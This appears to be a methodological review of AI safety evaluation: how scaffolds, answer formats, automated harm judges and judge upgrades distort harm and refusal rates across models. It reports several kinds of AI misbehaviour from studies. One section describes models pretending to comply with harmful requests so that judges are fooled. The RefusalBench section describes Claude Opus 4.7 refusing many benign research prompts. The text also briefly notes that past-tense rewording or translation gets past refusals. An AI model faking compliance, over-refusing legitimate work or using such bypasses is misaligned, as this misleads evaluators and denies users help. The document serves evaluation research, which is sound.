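The 7.3-point loss applies to anyone who sends these questions through this scaffold. But it is weak evidence that a product built on map-reduce would be less safe, because few users attach a list of options to their requests. An evaluator has to check what the scaffold passed to the model to tell whether the model's behaviour changed or the test did.

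### Multiple choice or free text

Because the answer options had been lost, Gringras tested how much the answer format matters by itself. He gave five models 220 questions, once with the options and once as open-ended questions.

| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy test | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
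| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety tests, models scored about 5 to 20 points higher without the answer options. Listing the flattering answer may make a model more likely to choose it, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

The comparison changes the scoring along with the format. Software scored the multiple-choice answers by their letter, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, with separate instructions for each benchmark. If that judge was lenient about sycophancy, some of the 19.6 points come from the judge rather than the format. The ten questions about AI were meant to help rule this out, since a generally lenient judge should have raised that score too. But with so few questions, the 95% interval for the difference in that score runs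 from −16 to +15 points, which is too wide to rule out much.

The drop on MMLU is also inconclusive, because some of the questions made little sense without their answer options. Removing three such questions reduced the drop under direct use from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

Many harm and refusal tests already use open-ended answers, so evaluators shouldn't add or subtract 5 to 20 points from their rates. The result matters most when comparing a multiple-choice safety score with the model's behavior in conversation, or with a later version's open-ended score.

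### Asking the model to check for bias

A scaffold's wording can affect scores as much as its structure. In a follow-up with 300 BBQ questions, Gringras sent each question through the same chain of four calls and changed only the instructions. With minimal instructions, no model's score moved by more than 4 points from its score in direct use. When the instructions pressed the model to look for bias, all six models scored lower, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral).

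In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the later analysis suggests that such instructions mostly made the models too cautious, although the paper's heading for this result says the instructions make bias worse. Most of the loss came from questions that the passage does answer, where the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. BBQ counts these overcautious answers as errors, just as it does stereotyped ones.

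On TruthfulQA, pressing models to look for misconceptions raised every model's score, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. Gringras treats both results as descriptive because he didn't apply the statistical tests he had registered for this part.

### What changed between March and October

The first version of the paper appeared in March 2026. The 1 October revision keeps the main result for map-reduce but changes several others substantially.

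| Result | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Scored answers | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Pooled effect of map-reduce | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| Pooled effect of the critic | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.8 (significant) |
| Non-sycophantic answers, direct use | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| BBQ, open-ended minus multiple choice | +16.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Variation explained by the benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
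| Variation explained by the scaffold | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.000 | 0.251 |

Of the 2,696 answers that Gringras excluded, 2,000 were labelled as Gemini 3 Pro's answers to the sycophancy test but came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. These answers had given "Gemini 3 Pro" by far the lowest score in the test, with 6% non-sycophantic answers. In March, all three scaffolds seemed to reduce sycophancy by 2.1 to 2.5 points. Without the mislabelled answers, only the critic scaffold has a significant effect.

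The BBQ format gap shrank for another reason. The open-ended scores and the multiple-choice scores on questions with enough information stayed the same, but the safe rate for multiple-choice answers to ambiguous questions rose from about 76% to 97%. Since the number of answers didn't change, Gringras must have relabelled some of them. In March, he attributed most of the gap to ambiguous questions, on which models could freely say that they didn't know. Those questions now account for only 21% of the gap.

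The revision also drops the claim that scaffold effects vanish once the format is held constant. The "map-reduce" scaffold in the format experiment had its splitting step switched off, so every call included the full question, and the experiment could hardly have shown what happens when a scaffold splits questions. The best remaining evidence for the effect of losing the answer options is the variant that restored them.

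The descriptions of ReAct also conflict. In the revision, it has a calculator, a scratchpad and a search tool for the prompt, but in the March version it has no tools. Anyone reproducing the experiment from the March paper would have built a different pipeline from the one described in the revision.

The March version included answers from the wrong model, even though Gringras had taken more precautions than most evaluators do. He registered his plan, hid the models' identities from the judge, and reported that the format result passed all 18 checks. He deserves credit for correcting the record, but this error is a good reason to store the exact model identifier that the provider returns with every answer.

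He also discloses a conflict of interest, having built the pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points and makes the small effects of ReAct and the critic non-significant. This comparison measures how much Opus's scores contribute to the results, but not whether the prompts and the answer-reading software happen to suit Opus. Only somebody with an independently built pipeline could check that.

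### Can four benchmarks rank the models?

In the revised analysis, the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in the answers and the scaffold explains 0.5%. A scaffold can matter despite this small share, because each answer is either safe or unsafe and most of the variation is between individual answers. A loss of 7.3 points under one condition out of four explains only about half a percent of the variation, so the 7.3 points and the 0.5% describe the same effect. The benchmark's large share mostly reflects differences in difficulty. Under direct use, models gave the desired answer on 90.8% of BBQ questions but on only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions.

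Averages also conceal how much the effect differs between models. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA scores under the four conditions spanned 47.5 points.

To find out whether a single overall safety score could rank models reliably, Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient. It compares real differences between models with differences that arise from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test:

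G = (variance between models) / (variance between models + error variance)

If G is close to 1, another set of benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kinds would rank the models in nearly the same order. If G is close to 0, the ranking from one set doesn't help predict the ranking from another.

The estimated coefficient is 0.251. Gringras's variance figure implies that the models' underlying overall scores have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The error from using these four benchmarks and four conditions has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, mostly because different models do well on different benchmarks. He projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.51, which is still modest.

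However, the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0 to 0.879, so the overall score could be useless for ranking models or could rank them well. The data are evidence only against nearly perfect reliability. The calculation uses just five models, because Gemini had no valid sycophancy answers. The estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy test.

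In March, the estimated coefficient was exactly zero, and Gringras concluded that rankings reverse completely between benchmarks. The mislabelled answers made this conclusion seem more likely. "Gemini 3 Pro" scored 93.5% on BBQ and TruthfulQA combined but 6% on the sycophancy test, and such inconsistency lowers the coefficient. In the revision, Gringras claims only that the data don't support using one overall score for deployment decisions.

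The coefficient also depends on which models are tested. If they are all about equally safe overall, it will be low no matter how careful the measurement is. And it applies to an average over four different properties, so a low value wouldn't mean that a harm rate on one fixed prompt set is unreliable.

### Do rankings survive when scores move?

In the sycophancy results, changing the pipeline moved some models' scores much more than others', so old and new results may rank the models differently.

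| Non-sycophantic answers | Direct, 500 questions | Map-reduce, same 500 | Multiple choice, 70 questions | Open-ended, same 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

Under map-reduce, Opus lost 16.8 points and fell from first place to third, while Llama 4 gained 18.8 points. The average over the five models barely changed. In the format experiment, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points with multiple choice and trailed it by 15 points with open-ended answers. Llama 4 came last in every column.

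A possible reason for Opus's loss is that its sub-questions often repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. When they did, 18.7% of its final answers resisted the user's view, compared with 46.0% when they didn't. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the questions in the two groups may differ in other ways.

The choice of questions also seems to matter. With multiple choice, Opus was 6.5 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on the 500 questions but 15 points behind on the 70. The comparison isn't exact, because the results on the 70 combine direct use with a second procedure. With so few questions, chance alone could also easily shift the gap between two models by ten points.

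Other changes left the order largely intact. The next table counts how many pairs of models swapped places.

| Change to the pipeline | Effect on individual models, in points | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to look for bias (BBQ) | −22.0 to −2.3 | 1 of 15 |
| Instructions to look for misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.4 to +18.7 | 1 of 15 |
| Open-ended answers (sycophancy test) | +2.9 to +32.9 | 2 of 10 |
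| Map-reduce (sycophancy test) | −16.8 to +18.8 | 3 of 10 |

Some of these swaps involve near-ties, such as GPT-5.2's 0.7-point lead over Llama 4 before the bias instructions. Models that were far apart usually kept their order, but the gap between them could change a lot. Opus's lead over Mistral on BBQ, for example, grew from 7.6 to 27.3 points.

This is a problem for comparisons between model versions, which tend to be closer to each other than Opus and Mistral are. A new format or scaffold changes results by different amounts for different models, so an evaluator can't correct the old results by adding a fixed number of points and has to run the old version through the new pipeline.

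### Small prompt sets and small differences in software

All this evidence is about bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, and most of it comes from multiple-choice tests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find that tests of whether models resist harmful requests are also fragile.

The first criticism is that the prompt sets are too small. Common sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only some of them, sometimes as few as 40 or 50. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two papers that use different subsets of the same benchmark could easily report rates ten percentage points apart for the same model. Many papers also don't explain how the prompts were chosen.

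One reason researchers use small subsets is that some attacks take a lot of compute. The Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack, with its default settings, needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt. Beyer and colleagues point out that using a new subset saves less compute than it appears to, since other researchers must then rerun every earlier method on it. They suggest that each benchmark include a small fixed subset for development, and that researchers base their main claims on the full set.

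Beyer and colleagues ran that attack on Llama 3.1 8B in six ways a competent researcher might choose, to show how much the software matters.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict filtering | 77% |
| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filtering from a widely used attack program | 78% |
| Filtering that allows unusual characters | 73% |
| Model stored at lower numerical precision | 71% |
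| No system prompt | 47% |

Each row differs from the first setup in one way. The chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and ends, and the filter removes attack strings that a real user couldn't type. The smaller differences may be partly chance if the prompt set was of the usual size. Removing the system prompt lowered the rate by 30 points, far more than chance would explain. A developer who removed the system prompt between two versions could mistake the lower rate for a major safety improvement.

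The wording of a request can matter just as much. In Tech Against Terrorism's audit, the results depended heavily on who the user claimed to be. Beyer and colleagues note that putting a harmful request into the past tense or translating it has been enough to get past some models' refusals. Prompt sets that repeat one sentence pattern can miss such weaknesses.

Most of these sets also consist of short, single messages in English. Beyer and colleagues cite signs that models become less robust over several turns of conversation, and evidence that safety training in one language doesn't fully carry over to others. Neither finding shows whether the ranking of models would change. Results in other languages are also harder to interpret, because developers train and check automated judges mostly on English text. If a model's harm rate is higher in Hindi than in English, the model may be less safe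 in Hindi, or the judge may grade Hindi less accurately.

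## Checks of automated judges against human labels

Evaluators can check whether a judge makes different mistakes on different models' answers by having people label some of the same answers.

### From judge errors to a reported rate

Two numbers describe how a judge errs when it sorts answers into harmful and harmless. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. If a is the true harm rate, the judge correctly flags TPR × a of all answers and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − a), so the expected reported rate is:

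R = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. For 100 answers from each system, the figures work out like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
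| Harmful answers flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more harmful answers from system A and flags more harmless answers from system B as harmful. Each mistake reduces accuracy by the same amount, but a missed harmful answer lowers the reported harm rate, while a false alarm raises it.

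If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both systems, the difference between the reported rates would be:

R_B − R_A = (TPR − FPR) × (a_B − a_A)

Even a mediocre judge can compare two model versions if it errs equally often on both, because a judge that is better than chance would then shrink the true difference but not reverse it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system, which they say researchers rarely do.

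False alarms distort the reported harm rate most when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. The reported rate is about 5.9%, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. If a new model version halves the true rate, the reported rate falls only to about 5.4%.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for a gives an estimate of the true rate:

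a = (R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for system B. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using the correction for AI evaluations and estimating both error rates from a set of human-labelled answers.

The correction fails when TPR is close to FPR. If they are 55% and 45%, the evaluator divides by 0.1, and a 2-point error in the reported rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected one. If they are equal, the judge flags the same share of answers whatever the true rate is, so the evaluator cannot recover the true rate from that share.

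An evaluator also has to decide which answers people should label. At a true harm rate of 5%, a one-point error in the estimated FPR shifts the corrected rate 19 times as much as a one-point error in the TPR, because there are 19 harmless answers for every harmful one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a method for dividing the human labels between harmful and harmless answers that shortens the confidence interval.

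Correcting one model's rate with judge error rates measured on another model's answers can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the rates uncorrected. If the evaluator applies system A's error rates to system B, the corrected rate for B is (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. The gap between the two systems then grows from 14 points to 23, although the true difference is zero.

This also happens with real models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with a known answer key. According to the key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

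| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 38 points on Qwen's answers but only 9 points on Gemma's. Applying the same correction to both models therefore favoured the wrong one with high confidence, and correcting each model separately gave an interval too wide to be useful.

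Prediction-powered inference works differently. People label a random sample of the model's own answers, and the judge labels all of them. If H is the harm rate that people find in the sample, the estimate is:

a = H + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight λ shrinks as the judge's labels become less predictive of the human labels, so a useless judge barely changes the human estimate. Suppose people find 12% of a sample harmful, and the judge flags 18% of that sample and 20% of all answers. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 12% + 0.5 × (20% − 18%) = 13%.

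Fiedler found this method the most dependable of those tested, although its estimate for biology overstated Gemma's lead and its interval did not contain the true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared such methods in simulations with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels for 2,000 answers. According to Fiedler, prediction-powered inference was more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula in those simulations, especially with poor judges.

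Fiedler suggests checking whether TPR − FPR differs between the two models before using shared error rates, but warns that finding no difference isn't enough. In the example of systems A and B, TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both, so this check would find no difference, yet sharing the error rates creates a gap of 23 points. An evaluator should compare TPR and FPR separately.

### Four judges on adversarial answers

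Developers usually validate a safety judge on a fixed set of answers, and many report high agreement with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges on the kinds of answers attacks produce. It used 100 HarmBench requests, four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five prompting methods, from plain requests to automated attacks.

People rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The research team rated 2,370 answers, and labellers on the platform Labelbox rated another 4,272. The team reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with them on whether the answer was harmful in 95% of cases.

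On a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, four automated judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) did only slightly better on average than the 50% expected from guessing.

The judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the answers. For plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Across all the judges, accuracy was slightly lower on answers from the smaller models.

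The attack mattered too. On Llama's answers under the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack, JailJudge scored a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one 64% of the time. With a variant of that attack that uses a judge's feedback, the figure was 48%, which is about chance, so moving JailJudge's threshold wouldn't have helped.

Accuracy also differed between topics and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. The starting average is 57% in the text but 53% in a figure caption. Part of the gain may be regression to the mean, because the team apparently used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement.

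#### What the human labels cover

"Coin flip" describes the judges' accuracy on a selected group of answers. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had first screened all the answers, and people rated only those it labeled harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, so the remaining harmless answers were all ones that StrongREJECT had mislabeled.

If 10% of the answers in an evaluation are difficult to classify, and a judge is right about 55% of those and 99% of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 95%. The difficult answers can still determine the reported rate, especially when real harm is rare.

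The screening also means that no person saw the harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. This weakens the study's correction, which multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that people also call harmful). The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the misses, so it would give 38% and 45% for systems A and B, although both true rates are 50%.

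In one of the study's comparisons, an attack called Best-of-N, which can try up to 10,000 variations of a request, had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The drop is plausible because false alarms accumulate over so many attempts, but the new ranking also depends on the assumption that the judge misses about the same share of harmful answers under every attack.

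The published counts conflict as well. The study reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is only 22% of the total of 6,642 (given as 6,442 in one passage). StrongREJECT was correct about either 22% or 78% of the answers it flagged, depending on whether the counts or the percentages are right. The lower figure is more likely, because the study also reports that each rating from 1 to 5 was rarer than the one before.

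Finally, people rated whether the model complied, regardless of whether its answer would work, so malicious code that couldn't run still counted as harmful. A judge designed to flag only usable answers would disagree with these labels even if it applied its own definition perfectly.

#### Why more judges may not help

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a majority vote of the four judges would often repeat a shared mistake. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong.

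Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority vote does little to improve accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B picked the better of two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for judges from the developer MiniMax.

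### The same content in another style

HarmBench's classifier did much better in *Know Thy Judge* (2025), by Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, where it correctly labeled 83 of 100 answers from an existing benchmark for judges. Half of the answers were harmful. The classifier's accuracy evidently depends a lot on the answers it is given, so evaluators can't assume a judge's published accuracy will hold for a new model.

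Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 100 answers in other styles. Human labels for the new versions matched the original ones in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting hardly changed what was harmful. But the judges' error rates changed considerably when the answers read like stories. The last column below applies the formula to the published error rates, with a true harm rate of 50% throughout.

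| Judge | Harmful answers missed | False alarms | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |

If a new model version changed only by adopting a more narrative style, the harm rate measured by HarmBench's classifier would fall by 16 points, while the rate measured by Llama Guard would rise slightly. The test has only 50 harmful answers, so each additional miss raises the miss rate by 2 points, and the largest change, from 12% to 36%, represents 12 more missed answers. Rewriting the answers as bullet points changed the error rates by at most 6 points.

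Similar problems occur with answers that have not been rewritten. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which both judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. They also cite a HarmBench finding that measured success rates fall as the tested model writes longer answers. Extra text is unlikely to make a harmful answer harmless, so they suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length.

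### Answers that only look harmful

A model can also respond to a harmful request with instructions that sound dangerous but don't work. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B, which described how to synthesise chemicals that don't exist.

The study gave more than 80 models an explicit choice to refuse each harmful request, comply, or only pretend to comply. Many often chose to pretend, while others, such as GPT-5 and Kimi-K2, almost never did. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models pretended more often, but in some other families the smaller model of a generation did. Overall, pretending correlated only weakly with capability (r = 0.21).

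These shares don't show how often models fake answers in an ordinary evaluation, which doesn't offer faking as an option. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported that models sometimes seem to comply with a harmful request while giving a safe answer, and that this causes errors in automated scoring.

In a second experiment, the models were instructed to write convincing fakes, which eight judges then scored. More capable models' fakes got higher harm scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fooled every judge, including two designed to separate compliance from accuracy.

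It is hard to confirm that every fake recipe is useless, so the study's evidence is indirect. The study trained a simple classifier to detect dishonesty from the models' internal activity and tested it on maths problems, where a deliberately wrong answer is easy to verify. The same classifier marked the fake harmful answers as deceptive.

An automated judge that mistakes fake compliance for real compliance can seriously distort a comparison between versions. Suppose the old version refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, while the new one refuses 70 and gives answers to the other 30 that only look compliant. If the judge counts all 30 as harmful, the measured harm rate rises from 0% to 30%, although neither version gives the user anything usable.

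Human labels may not reveal that a judge is counting fake harmful answers as harmful. People who rate only compliance, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, would also call the fakes harmful, so the judge would appear to be right. People without specialist knowledge may not recognise a false recipe even when asked to check it. An evaluator who wants to measure whether answers give usable help needs experts for at least some topics.

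### Agreement on rankings and on single answers

Judges can disagree enough to reverse the ranking of two models. As an example, Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier attack study that scored two Claude models with two judges.

| | Rule-based judge | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 24% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 36% |

Sonnet looks more vulnerable than Haiku under the rule and much less vulnerable under the model judge. Two judges that were better than chance and each made errors at the same rates on both models would have preserved the true order. Unless the reversal is due to chance, at least one judge treated the two models' answers differently. Human labels are needed to tell which order is right.

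Other evidence is more reassuring about rankings. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models on 100 writing tasks, at 11 temperature settings. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On single answers, the average correlation between two judges' scores was only 0.72, or 0.67 on a measure that also penalises one judge for scoring consistently higher than the other.

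The two results are compatible, because averaging over 100 tasks cancels out many of the disagreements about single answers. The models were also easy to rank because they ranged from ones that hadn't been trained to follow instructions to strong reasoning models, with average scores from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. Judges that agree on this ranking may still disagree about how two successive versions of one model compare.

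The judges agreed partly because they had the same scoring guide. When each judge wrote its own guide, the correlation on single answers fell to about 0.24. Giving them the same list of headings, without shared criteria under each, restored 62% of the total agreement. The judges also agreed less about the answers of better models, so they may disagree more as models improve.

Even close agreement doesn't mean the scores are right. In one task, the judges praised a business plan for a tutoring company in China, and two scored it above 9. They missed that China had banned such businesses in 2021. Song and colleagues studied writing quality, but safety judges could also all miss the same problem.

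How well two judges agree also depends on what they label. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, they agreed much more closely on over-refusal than on harmful compliance.

Two judges' scores aren't necessarily interchangeable, even if they rank models in the same order. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how strongly models warned investors about possible fraud. On 250 observations, the two judges ranked the models identically, but Claude's scores were about 0.33 points lower.

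### Replacing the judge

Anyone who tracks a harm rate for several years will probably have to change the judge, since providers retire old models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Three pairs of old and new open-weight judges scored the same research proposals with the same instructions.

| Upgrade | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Tied pairs |
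|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The newer judges weren't consistently stricter. The worst problem, which the average doesn't show, was that Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each. When it reviewed code, its scores still separated good work from bad, so an evaluator has to test a new judge on the task it will be used for. Some of the changes in the top 30% would also occur between two runs of the same judge, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6.

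Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change and recommend a different response to each:

- If all the scores shift but their order stays the same, a formula can convert the old scores into new ones.
- If the order changes, the new judge has to score the old answers again.
- If the judge stops distinguishing between answers, nobody should use it for that task.

One proposed check for these changes uses about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples before the new judge goes into use. Its thresholds were chosen after much of the data had been seen, but the check also gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

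With harmful-or-harmless labels, even a consistent shift between judges is hard to correct by subtraction, because its effect on the measured harm rate depends on the true rate. Suppose the old judge has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, and the new one has 90% and 5%. For a model with a true harm rate of 5%, the measured rate rises about 3 points, from 5.9% to 9.3%. For a model with a true rate of 40%, it rises almost 6 points, from 33.2% to 39%.

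This shift doesn't show up in the new judge's accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled judgements and found no significant change in accuracy. But two equally accurate judges can still report different rates if one makes more false alarms and the other misses more true cases.

In *DREAMS* (2025), a materials science project, five Claude models applied the same rules to 145 test cases. Opus 4.8 raised 2 false alarms and missed 5 faulty cases, so it flagged 3 too few. Sonnet 4.6 raised 10 false alarms and missed 1, so it flagged 9 too many. Switching from Opus to Sonnet would raise the share of flagged cases by about 8 percentage points.

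The scoring instructions can change too, even if the judge model doesn't. *Who Drifted* (2026), which tries to separate changes in a judge from changes in the system it scores, simulated a silent policy update by telling the same judge to be stricter. In that study, a content filter also stopped the judge from scoring a few answers. Harm evaluations are more likely to trigger such filters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful requests for judging often led to account suspensions.

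Keeping the old judge avoids a break in the series, but its error rates can still change with each new model version, which may write in a different style or produce more convincing fakes. An evaluator therefore needs human labels on a fresh random sample of answers from every version. The sample should include answers the judge labeled harmless, because the evaluator can't otherwise estimate how many harmful ones it missed.

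## Studies that compare successive model versions

The most direct way to find out whether a new model version refuses more or gives more harmful answers is to give the old and new versions the same requests. Few studies do this. Those that do differ in whether they retest the old version or reuse its earlier results, and in whether the same judge labels all the answers.

### Three versions of Claude Opus

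*RefusalBench* tested 19 models in May 2026 on requests for help with biological research. Its 141 prompts form 47 matched sets of three. Each set applies the same kind of request to a benign subject, a borderline subject, and a "dual-use" subject, where the knowledge could serve both legitimate research and weapons. Each model received every prompt five times, with the same short system prompt. Three language models labelled the answers by majority vote, and none came from a company with a model in the main test.

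Anthropic still offered its older models, so the researchers could test three versions of Claude Opus in the same month.

| Share of answers that were refusals | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline prompts | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All prompts | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Based on the majority of the five answers to each prompt, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts. Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 others, 21 of which were benign. This is a clear exception to Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that one snapshot represents its model family reasonably well.

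The researchers conclude that the change made Opus worse at telling legitimate requests from dangerous ones, without making it safer. The table supports the point about legitimate requests, but the benchmark couldn't have shown a gain in safety because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and all 75 attempts at a separate set of 15 clearly harmful requests. If Anthropic had made Opus 4.7 harder to fool with disguised requests, this test would not have detected it.

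The 76.6% isn't a general over-refusal rate either. Across the four Anthropic models in the test, refusals of benign prompts ranged from 10% for one kind of task to 100% for another, so a different mix of tasks would give a different figure. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result, because they all work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, which builds AI tools for this kind of research. They have published the 141 prompts, so others can check whether the benign ones are benign.

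### Why refusal rates and Youden's J disagree

To measure how well a model tells risky requests from benign ones, *RefusalBench* uses Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = refusal rate on risky prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

A model gets a J of 1 if it refuses every risky prompt and no benign one, and a J of 0 if it refuses every prompt or none.

The overall refusal rate is roughly the average of the rates on benign, borderline and dual-use prompts. Refusing a benign prompt therefore raises the overall rate but lowers J. From Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the overall rate rose by 15.9 points while J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

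| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Overall refusal rate | J with dual-use prompts | J with clearly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
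| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, but it refused benign prompts almost as often as risky ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but first by J.

J also depends on which prompts count as risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks eighth of the 19 models if they are the dual-use prompts, and second if they are the 15 clearly harmful ones. In the dual-use version, a model scores higher for refusing prompts that the researchers wrote to have a legitimate research purpose. Gemini refused 96% of the clearly harmful requests and helped with most of the others. J can't show whether that is good judgement or carelessness, because the answer depends on what one thinks a model should do with dual-use research.

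The paper uses the dual-use version of J for its main results, while the public *RefusalBench* leaderboard uses the other version. Someone who compared Gemini's J of 0.13 in the paper with its 0.92 on the leaderboard could easily think that Google had greatly changed the model.

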